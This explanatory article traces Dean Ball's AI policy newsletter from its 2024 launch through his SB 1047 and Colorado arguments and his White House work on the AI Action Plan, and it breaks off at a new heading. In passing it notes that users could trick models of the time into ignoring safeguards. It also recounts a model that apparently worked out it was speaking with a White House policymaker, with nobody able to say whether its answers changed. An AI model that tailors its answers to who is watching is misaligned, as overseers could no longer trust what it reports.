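# Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional newsletter: its rise, its pause for government service and its return

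## What is Hyperdimensional, and how did it find its readers?

Hyperdimensional is American policy analyst Dean W. Ball's Substack newsletter on artificial intelligence and public policy. Ball started it on January 9, 2024 and wrote roughly once a week until April 2025, when he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and stopped publishing regularly. He resumed it in August 2025, after leaving government. He joined OpenAI in July 2026, having promised in the newsletter post *That Untravell'd World* that Hyperdimensional would stay "both active and independent". Many of its first readers came for his essays against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties and liability on the developers of the largest AI models.

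### From state policy to a newsletter

Ball graduated from Hamilton College with a history degree in 2014 and spent most of the next decade on subjects far from computing. *Biography* lists six years at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, where he worked on state and local policy and then directed the Adam Smith Society. He then ran the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation, which awards a college scholarship and organises school debates, and later managed a research programme for state and local governments at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. He mostly managed other people's research, but his own publications dealt with public pensions, infrastructure and the return of prisoners to society.

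In a year-end review for Hyperdimensional (2024), Ball wrote that by the summer of 2023 he wanted to write about AI full time because he was alarmed. Warnings of catastrophe had dominated the debate in the first half of that year, accompanied by proposals for very broad state authority over computing. Ball believed that planning and regulation had already taken away America's ability to innovate in the physical world, and he feared that AI would become the pretext for doing the same in the digital world.

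Ball's cautious plan was to write a paper for a small political theory conference, then turn it into something policymakers could use. The paper, "Neither Harbour nor Floor", took its title from the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who compared politics to sailing a sea with no port and no bottom, where the whole task is to stay afloat. Ball presented it in September 2023, placed opinion pieces in established outlets, and talked to think tank executives about a job. One opening looked very promising, but the think tank turned him down on January 8, 2024. He concluded that the only way to make a career of writing about AI policy was to write about it every week, in a medium he alone controlled, and he launched Hyperdimensional less than 24 hours after the rejection. Moving from management to writing meant an immediate pay cut, he recalled in *Know Thyself*, the August 2025 Hyperdimensional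 post announcing his departure from government.

The story of the rejection comes from Ball himself, but a notice from early 2024 fits the timing. The Alexander Hamilton Institute, an educational body on whose board he sits, announced the newsletter's launch and described an essay of January 11 on why he did not lose sleep over existential risk from AI. It gave his job as senior program manager at Hoover, so he began the newsletter while working full-time. He got a writing job within the year, and the newsletter seems to have served as the writing sample he had lacked in January. That autumn, on a podcast about the governor's veto of SB 1047 from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the hosts introduced him as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

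### The programme of the first post

Ball opened Hyperdimensional by stating his aims, which were to present "an informed case for techno-optimism", teach readers what AI systems can and cannot do, and describe their risks based on evidence. He also listed problems he hoped to work on, including whether the user or the maker is to blame when someone misuses software, how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer code, and how regulators should approve drugs once new therapies arrive faster and suit individual patients. Nearly all of the problems concern law and institutions, and only a few require much knowledge of machine learning.

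The list rested on Ball's theory of history, which held that changes in technology alter what people and organisations can do, and that forms of government shift as a result. In one of his examples, better metalworking in the Renaissance allowed more precise mechanisms, which led to weight-driven clocks far more accurate than water clocks. Accurate timekeeping made many of Isaac Newton's experiments possible and let industry measure output per hour. In another example, better ships opened global commerce, which required common measures and central records, and so favoured large centralised governments over the small polities of early modern Europe. Ball borrowed the economic historian Joel Mokyr's word "macroinvention" for an invention that affects most areas of life, and he counted AI as one. Since earlier macroinventions had overturned political orders that looked permanent, he saw no reason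 to expect the present order to survive AI unchanged.

He applied the theory to the American government of the twentieth century, the large administrative state that grew out of the New Deal and the Second World War. He wrote that this experiment had "largely failed", with high costs, heavy debt and public distrust, while private firms had become able to attempt things that once only states could. His example was the cloud computing network that let people do office work from home during the pandemic, which he said companies had built without government help, oversight or planning. That claim is too strong, because the internet on which the network runs descends from research that the US Defense Department paid for, but no public agency planned or ran the shift to remote work.

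In the passage most relevant to his later writing, Ball doubted that the state could ensure that AI spreads through society in a wholly "beneficial" way, because nobody knows what the word concretely means for a technology with so many uses. People would have to work this out together, slowly and imperfectly. He also believed that governments can slow technical progress only so much, cannot stop knowledge from spreading, and cannot use regulation to make a general-purpose technology impossible to abuse.

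This argument has force against a broad mandate to make AI good for society. It has much less against rules aimed at particular harms, because a legislator need not know what a good society looks like to know that an engineered pandemic is bad. Ball has since said something close to this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit whose podcast spends much of its time on catastrophic risks. He mocked the idea that it is enough to hold the terrorist liable for the pandemic, and said that AI companies do have a responsibility to reduce some well-known dangers. His worry that precaution may itself cause the damage has lasted. He ended his essay of January 11, 2024 with the thought that vague anxiety about the future, and the measures people take to calm it, can bring about the outcome they fear. In the interview, after his time in the White House, he opposed most AI regulation for almost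 the same reason, saying that early rules may lock society into a bad arrangement.

Ball called his perspective "classical liberal", meaning the older liberalism of writers such as Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill, who favoured free trade, private property, equal law and a state with limited powers. The adjective is needed because "liberal" alone usually means someone on the centre-left in American usage. Libertarians carry the same commitments further. Many would confine the state to police, courts and defence, and some would abolish it, whereas classical liberals generally accept public goods and some regulation. The border is blurred, and Ball's own list of the primary functions of government (security, the rule of law and the protection of property) would satisfy plenty of libertarians. But he stated his scepticism as a presumption that evidence could overcome, and he took on projects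 that are not typically libertarian. One of his aims was to find ways for government to do its work better with AI, and at the end of 2024 he wrote that regulation and bureaucracy are necessary and counted himself among the reformers of the system. Hyperdimensional's "About" page still carried the classical liberal label, in the words of the first post, after he had left government and joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

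In June 2026, when he announced his move to OpenAI, Ball described the founding ideas rather differently, saying he had built the newsletter on two intuitions. The first was that frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, would be a new kind of institution with new relations to the rest of society. The second was that AI would need some regulation but would also make new forms of governance possible. The welcome post clearly expresses the second intuition but only sketches the first. In it, Ball wrote about powerful technology firms in general and mentioned the creation of superintelligence alongside colonising Mars. He came to focus on the labs through the subjects he took up afterwards.

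### Growth

All the figures for the newsletter's size come from Ball. He began with 40 subscribers and reported well over 3,200 in December 2024, after 58 posts. In the April 2025 post announcing his government job, he counted 75 earlier essays and an audience of more than 7,500. By those numbers, the readership more than doubled in about four months, after the fight over SB 1047 had ended.

In January 2026, introducing Hyperdimensional's *Measure Up (Re-posted)* (2026), Ball wrote that in late 2024 he had had "something like half" his current subscribers. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier figures. Doubling the 3,200 he had in late 2024 gives 6,400, fewer than the 7,500 he reported in April 2025. Perhaps the "audience" he reported in April included people who followed him on Substack without subscribing, or perhaps he was speaking loosely in January. The 7,500 is best read as a rough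 figure for reach.

Ball credits SB 1047 with bringing his first wave of readers. His February 2024 post on the bill was among the earliest he published and the first to attract much attention, and he doubted that he would have had even modest success without the bill. He also reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, had cited his essays as an influence on his own view of the bill. Ball was lucky that his newsletter, then only a few weeks old, had a detailed position on a bill that went on to divide the whole field. But he also needed to know how to read a bill, and his ten years among state and local policy people had prepared him for that better than it might have seemed.

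Institutions also helped the newsletter find readers. In 2024 Ball was a fellow in a blog-building programme at the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that supports writers on technological progress. Its *Dean Ball* page describes his work as "Exploring AI and classical liberalism". The Mercatus Center's *Dean W. Ball* page listed newsletter posts among his expert commentary, so essays from his one-man publication also appeared under a research centre's name.

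Likes on individual posts are another rough measure of readership. On the newsletter's home page in early March 2026, the most popular older essays had 167 likes each, while "Clawed", a new essay on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, had 757. Likes reveal little about who is reading, but the gap suggests that the newsletter still drew its largest audiences when Ball wrote about an ongoing political fight, as it had in 2024.

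### What the readers got

Much of the newsletter comments on other people's proposals, especially state bills. Few general readers follow these bills, though they can bind companies anywhere in the country that do business in the state. Ball followed them routinely, and by the end of 2025 he had a custom program that collected the AI policy moves of every state's legislature and executive and turned them into a report for him, as he described in *Dice in the Air* (2025). State bills also raise the question of preemption, in which a federal law or policy displaces state laws on the same subject. If dozens of states write their own rules for AI, Congress may want to replace them with a single set. Ball pointed out that nearly every technology is subject to some kind of preemptive federal rules, and he worried that the quarrels of 2025 were turning a varied coalition against the idea of preemption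 itself.

Alongside his posts on legislation, Ball published essays on other subjects. An early one, "Humanity's Next Leap", compared AI with the invention of writing, as the Alexander Hamilton Institute noted at the time. "Measure Up", from late 2024, is mostly about pianos. In the 1790s, piano makers reinforced the frames with iron, strengthened the strings and improved the pedals, and Beethoven wrote music for these instruments that would have been unplayable on older ones. Ball used this history to ask whether machine intelligence is more like the piano, a tool, or more like Beethoven, an actor in its own right, and he left the question open. The essay contains almost nothing about policy, and in January 2026 he called it the best he had published in the newsletter so far.

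Ball also published regularly. By April 2025 he had written seventy-five essays, slightly more than one a week, and in 2024 he published over 200,000 words across all outlets. After his return he kept nearly the same pace for a while. His post list has twelve entries between November 7, 2025 and February 12, 2026, fourteen weeks that included the birth of his son. By June 2026 he had slowed to two or three posts a month. Every post has been free since the first day, and paid subscriptions are only a way to support the work. This made sense for a writer who wanted to persuade legislators and their staff, since a paywall would have shut some of them out.

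Outside opinion is favourable, though some of it comes from friends. The hosts of a 2024 Lawfare podcast called the newsletter "popular", but hosts often praise their guests. *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (Graves and Bodach, 2026) puts the newsletter first among the ways Ball had shaped AI policy, ahead of his work on the White House's AI strategy, but Zach Graves and Max Bodach, who run the Foundation for American Innovation, were congratulating a colleague. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) is more detached, and describes him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government.

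The most useful account of Ball's appeal comes from Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours and whose own worry about AI catastrophe puts him closer to the people Ball was arguing against. Wiblin said Ball had carved out a niche as someone who was very sceptical of most proposals for governing AI but engaged productively with their proponents and took seriously the chance that AI would upend society. Ball confirmed the last point in his first answer, putting the probability of superintelligence within twenty years above 80%. Opponents of AI regulation often argue that the technology is overhyped, whereas Ball expected its effects to be enormous and still opposed most of the proposed rules. Readers who were worried about AI could therefore argue with him without first settling whether it mattered.

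## What did it argue about SB 1047 and other state laws, and what did Ball later retract?

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Ball responded in Hyperdimensional with *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. That post and later ones argued that the bill would punish developers for other people's crimes, leave openly published models behind the frontier and give a state office too much power over a new technology. The legislature rewrote much of the bill before passing it that August, so some of his objections to the first draft do not apply to the final version.

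### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model became a developer with the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

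The duties all concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or serious crimes by a largely unsupervised model; or other harms of comparable severity. Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for these dangers. Before release, the developer had to run the tests, keep records good enough for outsiders to repeat them, and withhold the model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Yearly outside audits would begin in 2026, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters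 to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

The Attorney General could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for a later violation. For a model just over the threshold, that meant up to about $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages.

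The February draft was harsher. It extended to any model that performed as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, regardless of cost. Developers had to certify under penalty of perjury that a model had no "hazardous capability", or else train it under a long list of restrictions. A new Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology would oversee developers and charge them fees for the oversight.

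### Ball's case and the replies

Ball's main complaint was about misuse. The draft let developers certify a model only if they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that it had a hazardous capability, and he thought no honest developer could do that. He told GPT-4 in broken English that he was the IT director of a wastewater plant and needed all employees to reset their passwords. The model wrote a polished email that a hacker could have used for phishing, and it had no way to detect that the request was fraudulent. Whether such an email leads to disaster depends on the plant's security, which the developer cannot know. He added that Apple could not guarantee that nobody would commit a crime with a MacBook. In April he repeated the point in an email that the economist Tyler Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024).

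The phishing example is weaker than it looks, because the draft counted only capabilities that made a harm significantly easier to cause than it would be without a covered model, and a hacker with poor English has other ways to get a well-written email. Ball also wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety would be guilty of a felony. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and fears that AI could cause human extinction, accused him of reading the bill as extremely as possible. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball insisted on interpreting the bill as written, but he granted that perjury usually requires knowingly false testimony and that a forecast about a model is hard to describe that way.

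Wiener's amendments largely met this objection by removing the perjury clause and replacing certification with a duty of "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. In August, Ball wrote in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an essay for the technology publication Pirate Wires, that the basic structure had stayed the same and developers were still liable for major crimes that third parties committed. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he argued that the result might amount to strict liability, which applies however careful the developer has been. The bill's text makes that unlikely, because the factors it listed for judging reasonable care included the quality of a developer's safety protocol and how faithfully the developer followed it. Ball also described "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on infrastructure as a critical harm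 without mentioning that the attack had to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. His point about uncertainty was better, because users could trick nearly every model of the time into ignoring its safeguards, and no court had decided what reasonable care means for a product like that.

His second concern was open models, whose developers publish the trained weights so that anyone can run and alter them. Once the weights are out, a developer cannot stop others from removing the safety features. Ball also expected the draft's performance test to cover start-ups before long, since small teams kept matching older large models at a fraction of the cost. Mowshowitz replied that the bill banned no existing open model, and that the only firms likely to be covered soon were Meta and the French company Mistral, "not small start-ups". Ball pointed out that Mistral was less than a year old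 and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees. He did concede that, where he had written that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models, he should have written "foundation models", the large base models on which others build.

The $100 million threshold addressed the worry about start-ups, at least for companies with small training budgets. The final text also limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. But a company that wanted to publish the weights of a model above the threshold still had to take reasonable care over how others might modify it, and Ball thought this left open models at the frontier in "a kind of purgatory". Supporters could accept that description and still defend the rule, because if a model can help someone kill thousands of people and can't be recalled, there is good reason to take care before releasing it.

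Ball expected the Frontier Model Division to lack expertise and face pressure from lawyers, teachers, doctors and other groups whose work AI might disrupt. Mowshowitz thought critics like Ball wrongly assumed that officials enforce every law to the letter. Ball answered that anyone who had tried to build a nuclear power plant in the United States knew how literally officials can enforce rules, and that politics often guides any discretion they use. Wiener told Lawfare that he was "not wedded" to the division, and the August amendments replaced it with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Ball exaggerated when he called the board the same body in all but name. It would approve regulations on which models the law covered, but the Attorney General would enforce the law, and developers had only to "consider" state guidance on safety. Ball feared that such guidance would become binding in practice,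 which does happen, though the text did not require it.

More fundamentally, Ball and the bill's supporters disagreed about whether to regulate models at all. Ball pointed out that the harms in the bill were already crimes and that governments already spent heavily on preventing them. He asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm done with a computer, and thought everyone would agree that it would have made computing worse. He believed policy should respond to known facts, and he considered the predictions of eminent scientists only weak evidence. But he conceded that if models did become dangerous enough, something like the amended SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways" of dealing with them. His disagreement with the bill's supporters was therefore largely about timing. They wanted rules in place before there was clear evidence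 of danger, because the first such evidence might be a catastrophe.

They also thought the burden was small. Mowshowitz wrote on his Substack, thezvi, that the bill mostly asked developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The blogger Scott Alexander had expected to dislike the bill, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that Mowshowitz's analysis had convinced him it was "actually a pretty good bill" and that its critics had misrepresented it.

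Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, for reasons that had little in common with Ball's. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He did not mention open models or liability for misuse. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, nearly the opposite of Ball's argument. Ball got the outcome he wanted, but Newsom's reasoning pointed towards rules on high-risk uses, which Ball was coming to think worse than SB 1047.

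### Did Ball change Anthropic's mind?

In December 2024, Ball reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had cited his essays. He gave no reference, but he may have meant an interview from the previous month. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei calls many of the arguments against SB 1047 "intellectually dishonest" and says the claims that it would drive companies out of California or damage open source were mostly nonsense. He says there are better arguments against regulation and names Ball, "a very scholarly analyst" who studies how rules take on a life of their own or turn out badly designed. Amodei says Anthropic therefore wants regulation to be "surgical", because clumsy rules would discredit the cause of AI safety.

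This high praise connects Ball's work to how Amodei thought about regulation, but it does not show that Ball changed Amodei's position on the bill. In its August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", while Ball continued to oppose it. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company had helped influence the revisions. Ball called his own influence small, and if his essays affected the bill's text, they probably did so through Anthropic, which shared some of his worries and had the standing to bargain with Wiener.

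### The December 2024 self-critique

Shortly before Christmas, Ball listed his mistakes in a year-end Hyperdimensional post. He wrote that he had regarded the AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI, as "useful idiots" for state control at best and enthusiasts for it at worst. He had treated them as enemies, especially on X, and had presented SB 1047 as a fork in the road for civilisation. He believed he had contributed to, and perhaps helped create, "an unhealthy partisan divide". Kevin Frazier, a law professor who co-hosted the Lawfare discussion of the veto, had noticed the same divide and said the bill had become a litmus test for membership of the safety community.

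Ball dated his change in attitude to May 2024, when he had written that his opponents were mostly honest people arguing in good faith. He admitted that his tone took months longer to change. His August post on the amended bill still ended by suggesting that SB 1047 existed to satisfy civil servants' egos and make legislators feel important. By the end of that summer he had made friends in the safety community, and he wondered whether a less adversarial approach might have changed the result, though he thought it probably wouldn't have.

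Ball stood by his opposition to SB 1047 "in every way", while repeating that the final version was much better than the first. On the substance, he regretted having made SB 1047 the main outlet for his fear of state power, when a different bill deserved the attention.

### Colorado, and the trouble with regulating uses

That bill was Colorado's SB 205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. It aimed at "algorithmic discrimination". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from EPIC, a privacy advocacy group in Washington, calls it the first state law of its kind, covering important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing. Ball had been following the bill, but his short opinion piece against it came out on the day Polis signed it. He had also forced himself to write mostly kind words about SB 2, a similar Connecticut bill that failed. In December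 he retracted those words and wrote that he had been "entirely wrong".

He traced the error to a crude division of AI policy, in which rules on models were bad and rules on applications were good. This division doesn't account for how many people each kind of rule binds or what they must do before they can start. It is attractive because a model can do almost anything, while lawmakers understand uses such as lending or hiring.

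A Denver hotel company with 200 employees that used AI software to rank job applicants, for example, would have had no duties under SB 1047, because it trained no models. Under SB 205, hiring counted as a consequential decision, and software that was a "substantial factor" in it counted as high-risk. The company would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes, complete an impact assessment every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software and offer those it rejected an explanation and an appeal. If the rankings favoured younger applicants, the company could have broken the law even if nobody intended it, because SB 205 covered unequal results ("disparate impact"). A manager who asked an ordinary chatbot to pick the best ten from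 a stack of CVs might have triggered the same duties.

Ball feared that a hotel would take the easy way to avoid all this and not use AI. He compared the process to environmental permitting, where requirements that each look reasonable can together stop things from getting built. There is also a serious argument for the requirements. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal, but a rejected applicant cannot see how the software ranked her, and without records she has little chance of proving discrimination. Ball also overstated the danger when he wrote of "massive liability", since only the Attorney General could enforce the act. But he was right that a rule on uses of AI can burden far more people than a rule on models, and most of them have no compliance department.

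Ball predicted that Connecticut, Virginia, Texas and California would soon copy Colorado's law. He was especially worried by the Texas draft, which proposed a central regulator with far broader powers than the one in SB 1047. In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a Colorado-style bill but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, Connecticut's new version died in the House, and Texas enacted a much narrower law that prohibits AI systems built with the intent to discriminate.

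Colorado itself then gave up the original law. Legislators postponed its start to June 30, 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. LawFuel reports that the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, 2026, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on May 14. Ropes & Gray (2026) explain that the 2024 act will never take effect. The new law is due to start on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's suit might delay it.

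Under the replacement, the Denver hotel company would have no duty of care and no annual assessment. If the software "materially influenced" a decision to turn someone down, the company would have 30 days to describe the tool's role to that person, according to CFO Dive. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that the law limits developers' liability to uses they intended, marketed or contracted for, which is close to what Ball had wanted in California. The lopsided votes suggest that many Colorado legislators had come to share his view of SB 205. But the act never took effect, so nobody knows whether it would have deterred businesses as he predicted. The Justice Department challenged it on other grounds, arguing that its diversity provisions violated equal protection.

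### What Ball proposed instead

Ball also regretted having criticised more than he had proposed, though he had defended reporting requirements for frontier models as early as February 2024. That October he published an article in *Time* with Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI because he doubted it would handle very powerful AI responsibly. They proposed that frontier labs tell the public when a model reaches a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, publish their reasons for thinking the models safe, and let employees report dangers without fear of retaliation.

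Parts of Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal came directly from SB 1047, which would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and protected whistleblowers. They left out the bill's duty of care and the lawsuits that went with it. A lab with a poor safety plan would have to publish it but would not have to improve it. Ball saw this as an advantage, because nobody yet knew what a good plan contained and disclosure would help people find out. Someone who expects dangerous models soon could reasonably think disclosure is not enough. The idea later appeared in California's SB 53, which Ball supported.

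Ball made his larger proposal in an essay, "A Framework for the Private Governance of Artificial Intelligence", which he finished the weekend before he announced in Hyperdimensional that he was taking a White House job. Under this plan, a legislature would authorise a government body to license private organisations, each of which would write safety standards for frontier AI and check whether developers met them. Developers could choose whether to join, but only those that joined and met the standards would be protected from tort suits, the civil claims people bring for injuries, when a customer misused their model. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

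The scheme addresses most of Ball's objections to SB 1047. Developers would know in advance what they had to do to avoid liability for other people's crimes. Several organisations could try different standards, which suits a field without settled ones. No single state office would decide what counts as safe.

The main objection is that developers would choose their own examiners. An organisation that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient, and if several compete, the most lenient may attract the most clients. Credit rating agencies, paid by the banks whose securities they rated, gave top grades to mortgage bonds that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The licence is supposed to prevent this, since an organisation that lost it could no longer offer its clients legal protection. But the government would have to notice lax standards before a disaster exposed them, which would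 require officials who understand frontier models well enough to assess the examiners. Ball had opposed the Frontier Model Division partly because he did not believe California could find such officials.

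## Why did it stop in April 2025, and what did Ball do in government?

Ball stopped publishing regularly because he had taken a job at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as a senior advisor on AI and other new technologies. He announced the move in "Take Off", an April 2025 Hyperdimensional post. He told readers that the newsletter would no longer come out weekly, but that he intended to write again when he returned to the private sector. The archive would stay online, new paid subscriptions would be unavailable, and existing ones would end at their next renewal date, with earlier refunds on request. He added that his past essays, including the one on private governance, did not necessarily represent administration policy.

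Grace Dille, who reported Ball's resignation for the technology news site MeriTalk, wrote that he arrived in mid-April. He left on August 11, just under four months later, although 80,000 Hours put his time in government at five months.

Ball had not applied for a government job. Shortly after the November 2024 election, he published a list of things the new administration should do about AI, and people on their way into government got in touch, as he recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's August 2025 podcast interview, *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He spoke with Michael Kratsios, among others, who had served in the first Trump administration and was Trump's choice to run OSTP. Kratsios soon offered him a place, but the paperwork took months. Congress gives OSTP a small budget, so many of its staff are on loan from other agencies, universities or nonprofits.

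### An office with little formal power

Congress created OSTP to advise the president on science and technology. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a September 2025 interview with the newsletter Statecraft, Ball explained that the office has no budget to hand out and cannot give other agencies orders. He guessed that it had 25 or 30 people when he left, compared with about 150 under President Biden. Its staff get their way by being useful in meetings, or by having a task that everyone knows the president cares about.

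Ball worked under Kratsios and alongside David Sacks, the president's special advisor for AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, another senior policy advisor on AI. His role grew in late May, when Marco Rubio, who ran both the State Department and the National Security Council, reorganised the council and much of its technology work moved to OSTP. Anything "vaguely AI-related" then came to Ball. He thought the change made OSTP stronger inside the White House but weaker outside it, because cabinet secretaries find it harder to resist OSTP when the National Security Council is also pushing.

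In his September 2025 Hyperdimensional essay *What It's Like to Work at the White House*, Ball described a new advisor's typical first morning. A State Department official is about to speak in Indonesia, and somebody must approve the speech within two hours. Another department has found $27 million in unspent technology money and wants advice on using it. Three foreign delegations are due next week, and 27 interest groups want meetings. The advisor might have 20 minutes to think about each request at first, but after a month he has five at most. Ball compared the job to clinging to the hull of a gigantic ship and trying to cut a way in with a butter knife. He also loved it, and repeatedly described the feeling as "dopaminergic".

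Ball told Statecraft that the "deep state", meaning career officials who frustrate the presidents they serve, was "totally real". He cited memos that left out the background and gave him two hours to approve a recommendation. An overworked bureaucracy could just as well produce such memos. He was more positive on The Cognitive Revolution, where he marvelled at the technical standards behind every part of an airliner and said he had consistently seen skilled work. In the newsletter's first post he had judged that America's administrative state had largely failed, so a few months inside it seem to have softened his view somewhat.

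### How Ball drafted the AI Action Plan

Ball said in The Ringer's *American Democracy as We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026) that his main task was to help draft the administration's AI strategy. Trump had called for an "AI Action Plan" in the first days of his term, to replace Biden's executive order on AI, and more than 10,000 people and organisations had sent in comments. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio are the plan's named authors, and Ball calls himself its "primary staff drafter".

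He wrote the first draft of the plan in about two weeks. He had done most of the research before he took the job, and he later found that his notes from February were close to the published plan. By late April the draft was about three-quarters finished. He spent most of the next two and a half months getting other agencies to agree to it.

The White House normally calls together every agency with a stake in a policy and lets them all comment on the draft. Ball sent each agency only the passages that concerned it. If one of five recommendations under a heading named the Department of Energy, the department saw all five but not the rest of the plan. He estimated that this led to 20 to 40 small consultations at once. He wanted to avoid leaks, and he feared that officials commenting outside their own subjects would kill good ideas. When two agencies wanted different wording, he usually settled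 it because he was drafting the plan. He also used AI to rehearse objections, such as those a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission might raise. White House rules barred sharing draft documents with language models, so he described his ideas in general terms. He said that AI had written none of the plan.

Ball published a short post during the pause, *America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, the day Trump presented the plan. He thanked the agencies and wrote that their comments had made the document much stronger. He repeated the praise after he left government, which suggests it was more than the usual launch-day courtesy.

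### The plan and Ball's earlier essays

The plan contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. Ball said the agencies could carry out all of them under existing laws and budgets. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page groups them under three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, and leading in international diplomacy and security. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

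The plan's section on open models is close to what Ball had written during and after the fight over SB 1047. In November 2024, while he was at the Mercatus Center, he and Keegan McBride published "The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race" in *Just Security*. The plan would leave developers free to decide whether to publish their weights, and the government would create "a supportive environment" for those who did. It would also help start-ups and academics get computing power, for instance by encouraging a market where they could buy it for short periods instead of signing long contracts.

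The plan gives a leading role in evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which would test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Ball had defended the institute earlier in 2025, when the administration was dismissing recently hired federal employees. Caroline Nihill's *OSTP taps policy scholar Dean Ball as AI, emerging tech advisor* quotes his warning that the dismissals would have been an "existential threat" to the institute, since nearly all its staff were new. The tests would take place "in partnership with" developers, but the plan doesn't require them to take part or to hold back a model that does badly, both of which SB 1047 would have required.

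The plan calls for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, to lead a research programme on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, because developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer and the military needs systems it can predict. On The Cognitive Revolution, Ball gave the example of a model that had worked out it was talking to someone who had made AI policy at the White House. Nobody could tell him whether this changed its answers.

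The biosecurity section is stricter. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that check both orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead of trusting the institutions' word. The rule applies to laboratories and suppliers, who handle the dangerous material, and not to the developer of an AI model that might help someone design a pathogen. This is consistent with Ball's argument against SB 1047 that governments should concentrate on preventing the crime itself. The rule would do less against a terrorist who found a supplier abroad that did no checks, a gap the plan acknowledges by calling for work with allies.

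These similarities do not prove that each provision came from Ball. He certainly wrote much of the text and decided many disputes over wording. But he also said that a White House staffer's job is to carry out the president's aims, and the officials who vetted him asked him to predict what position Trump would take on questions Trump had probably never considered. Kratsios may have hired Ball because they already agreed about most of this. Only the April draft and the agencies' comments on it could show which ideas were Ball's and which he wrote down for others.

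There is better evidence about what Ball left out of the plan, which has almost nothing on how to govern frontier labs, although he had worked on that question until the week he joined. It omits both the disclosure duties he had proposed with Daniel Kokotajlo and his private governance scheme. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, from June 2026, he explained that governance was hard to raise inside the administration at the time, and that much of it needed new laws, whereas the plan covered only what the executive branch could do by itself. The need for new laws would explain why the plan has no liability shield, but it could still have advised officials on what to do when a model frightened them, and he now wished he had written that advice. He also thought the document read like three dozen separate objectives without a unifying strategy. He estimated that agencies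 had carried out 30 to 40% of it in eleven months, a figure outsiders cannot check because some of the work is classified.

### Money for states, and the failed moratorium

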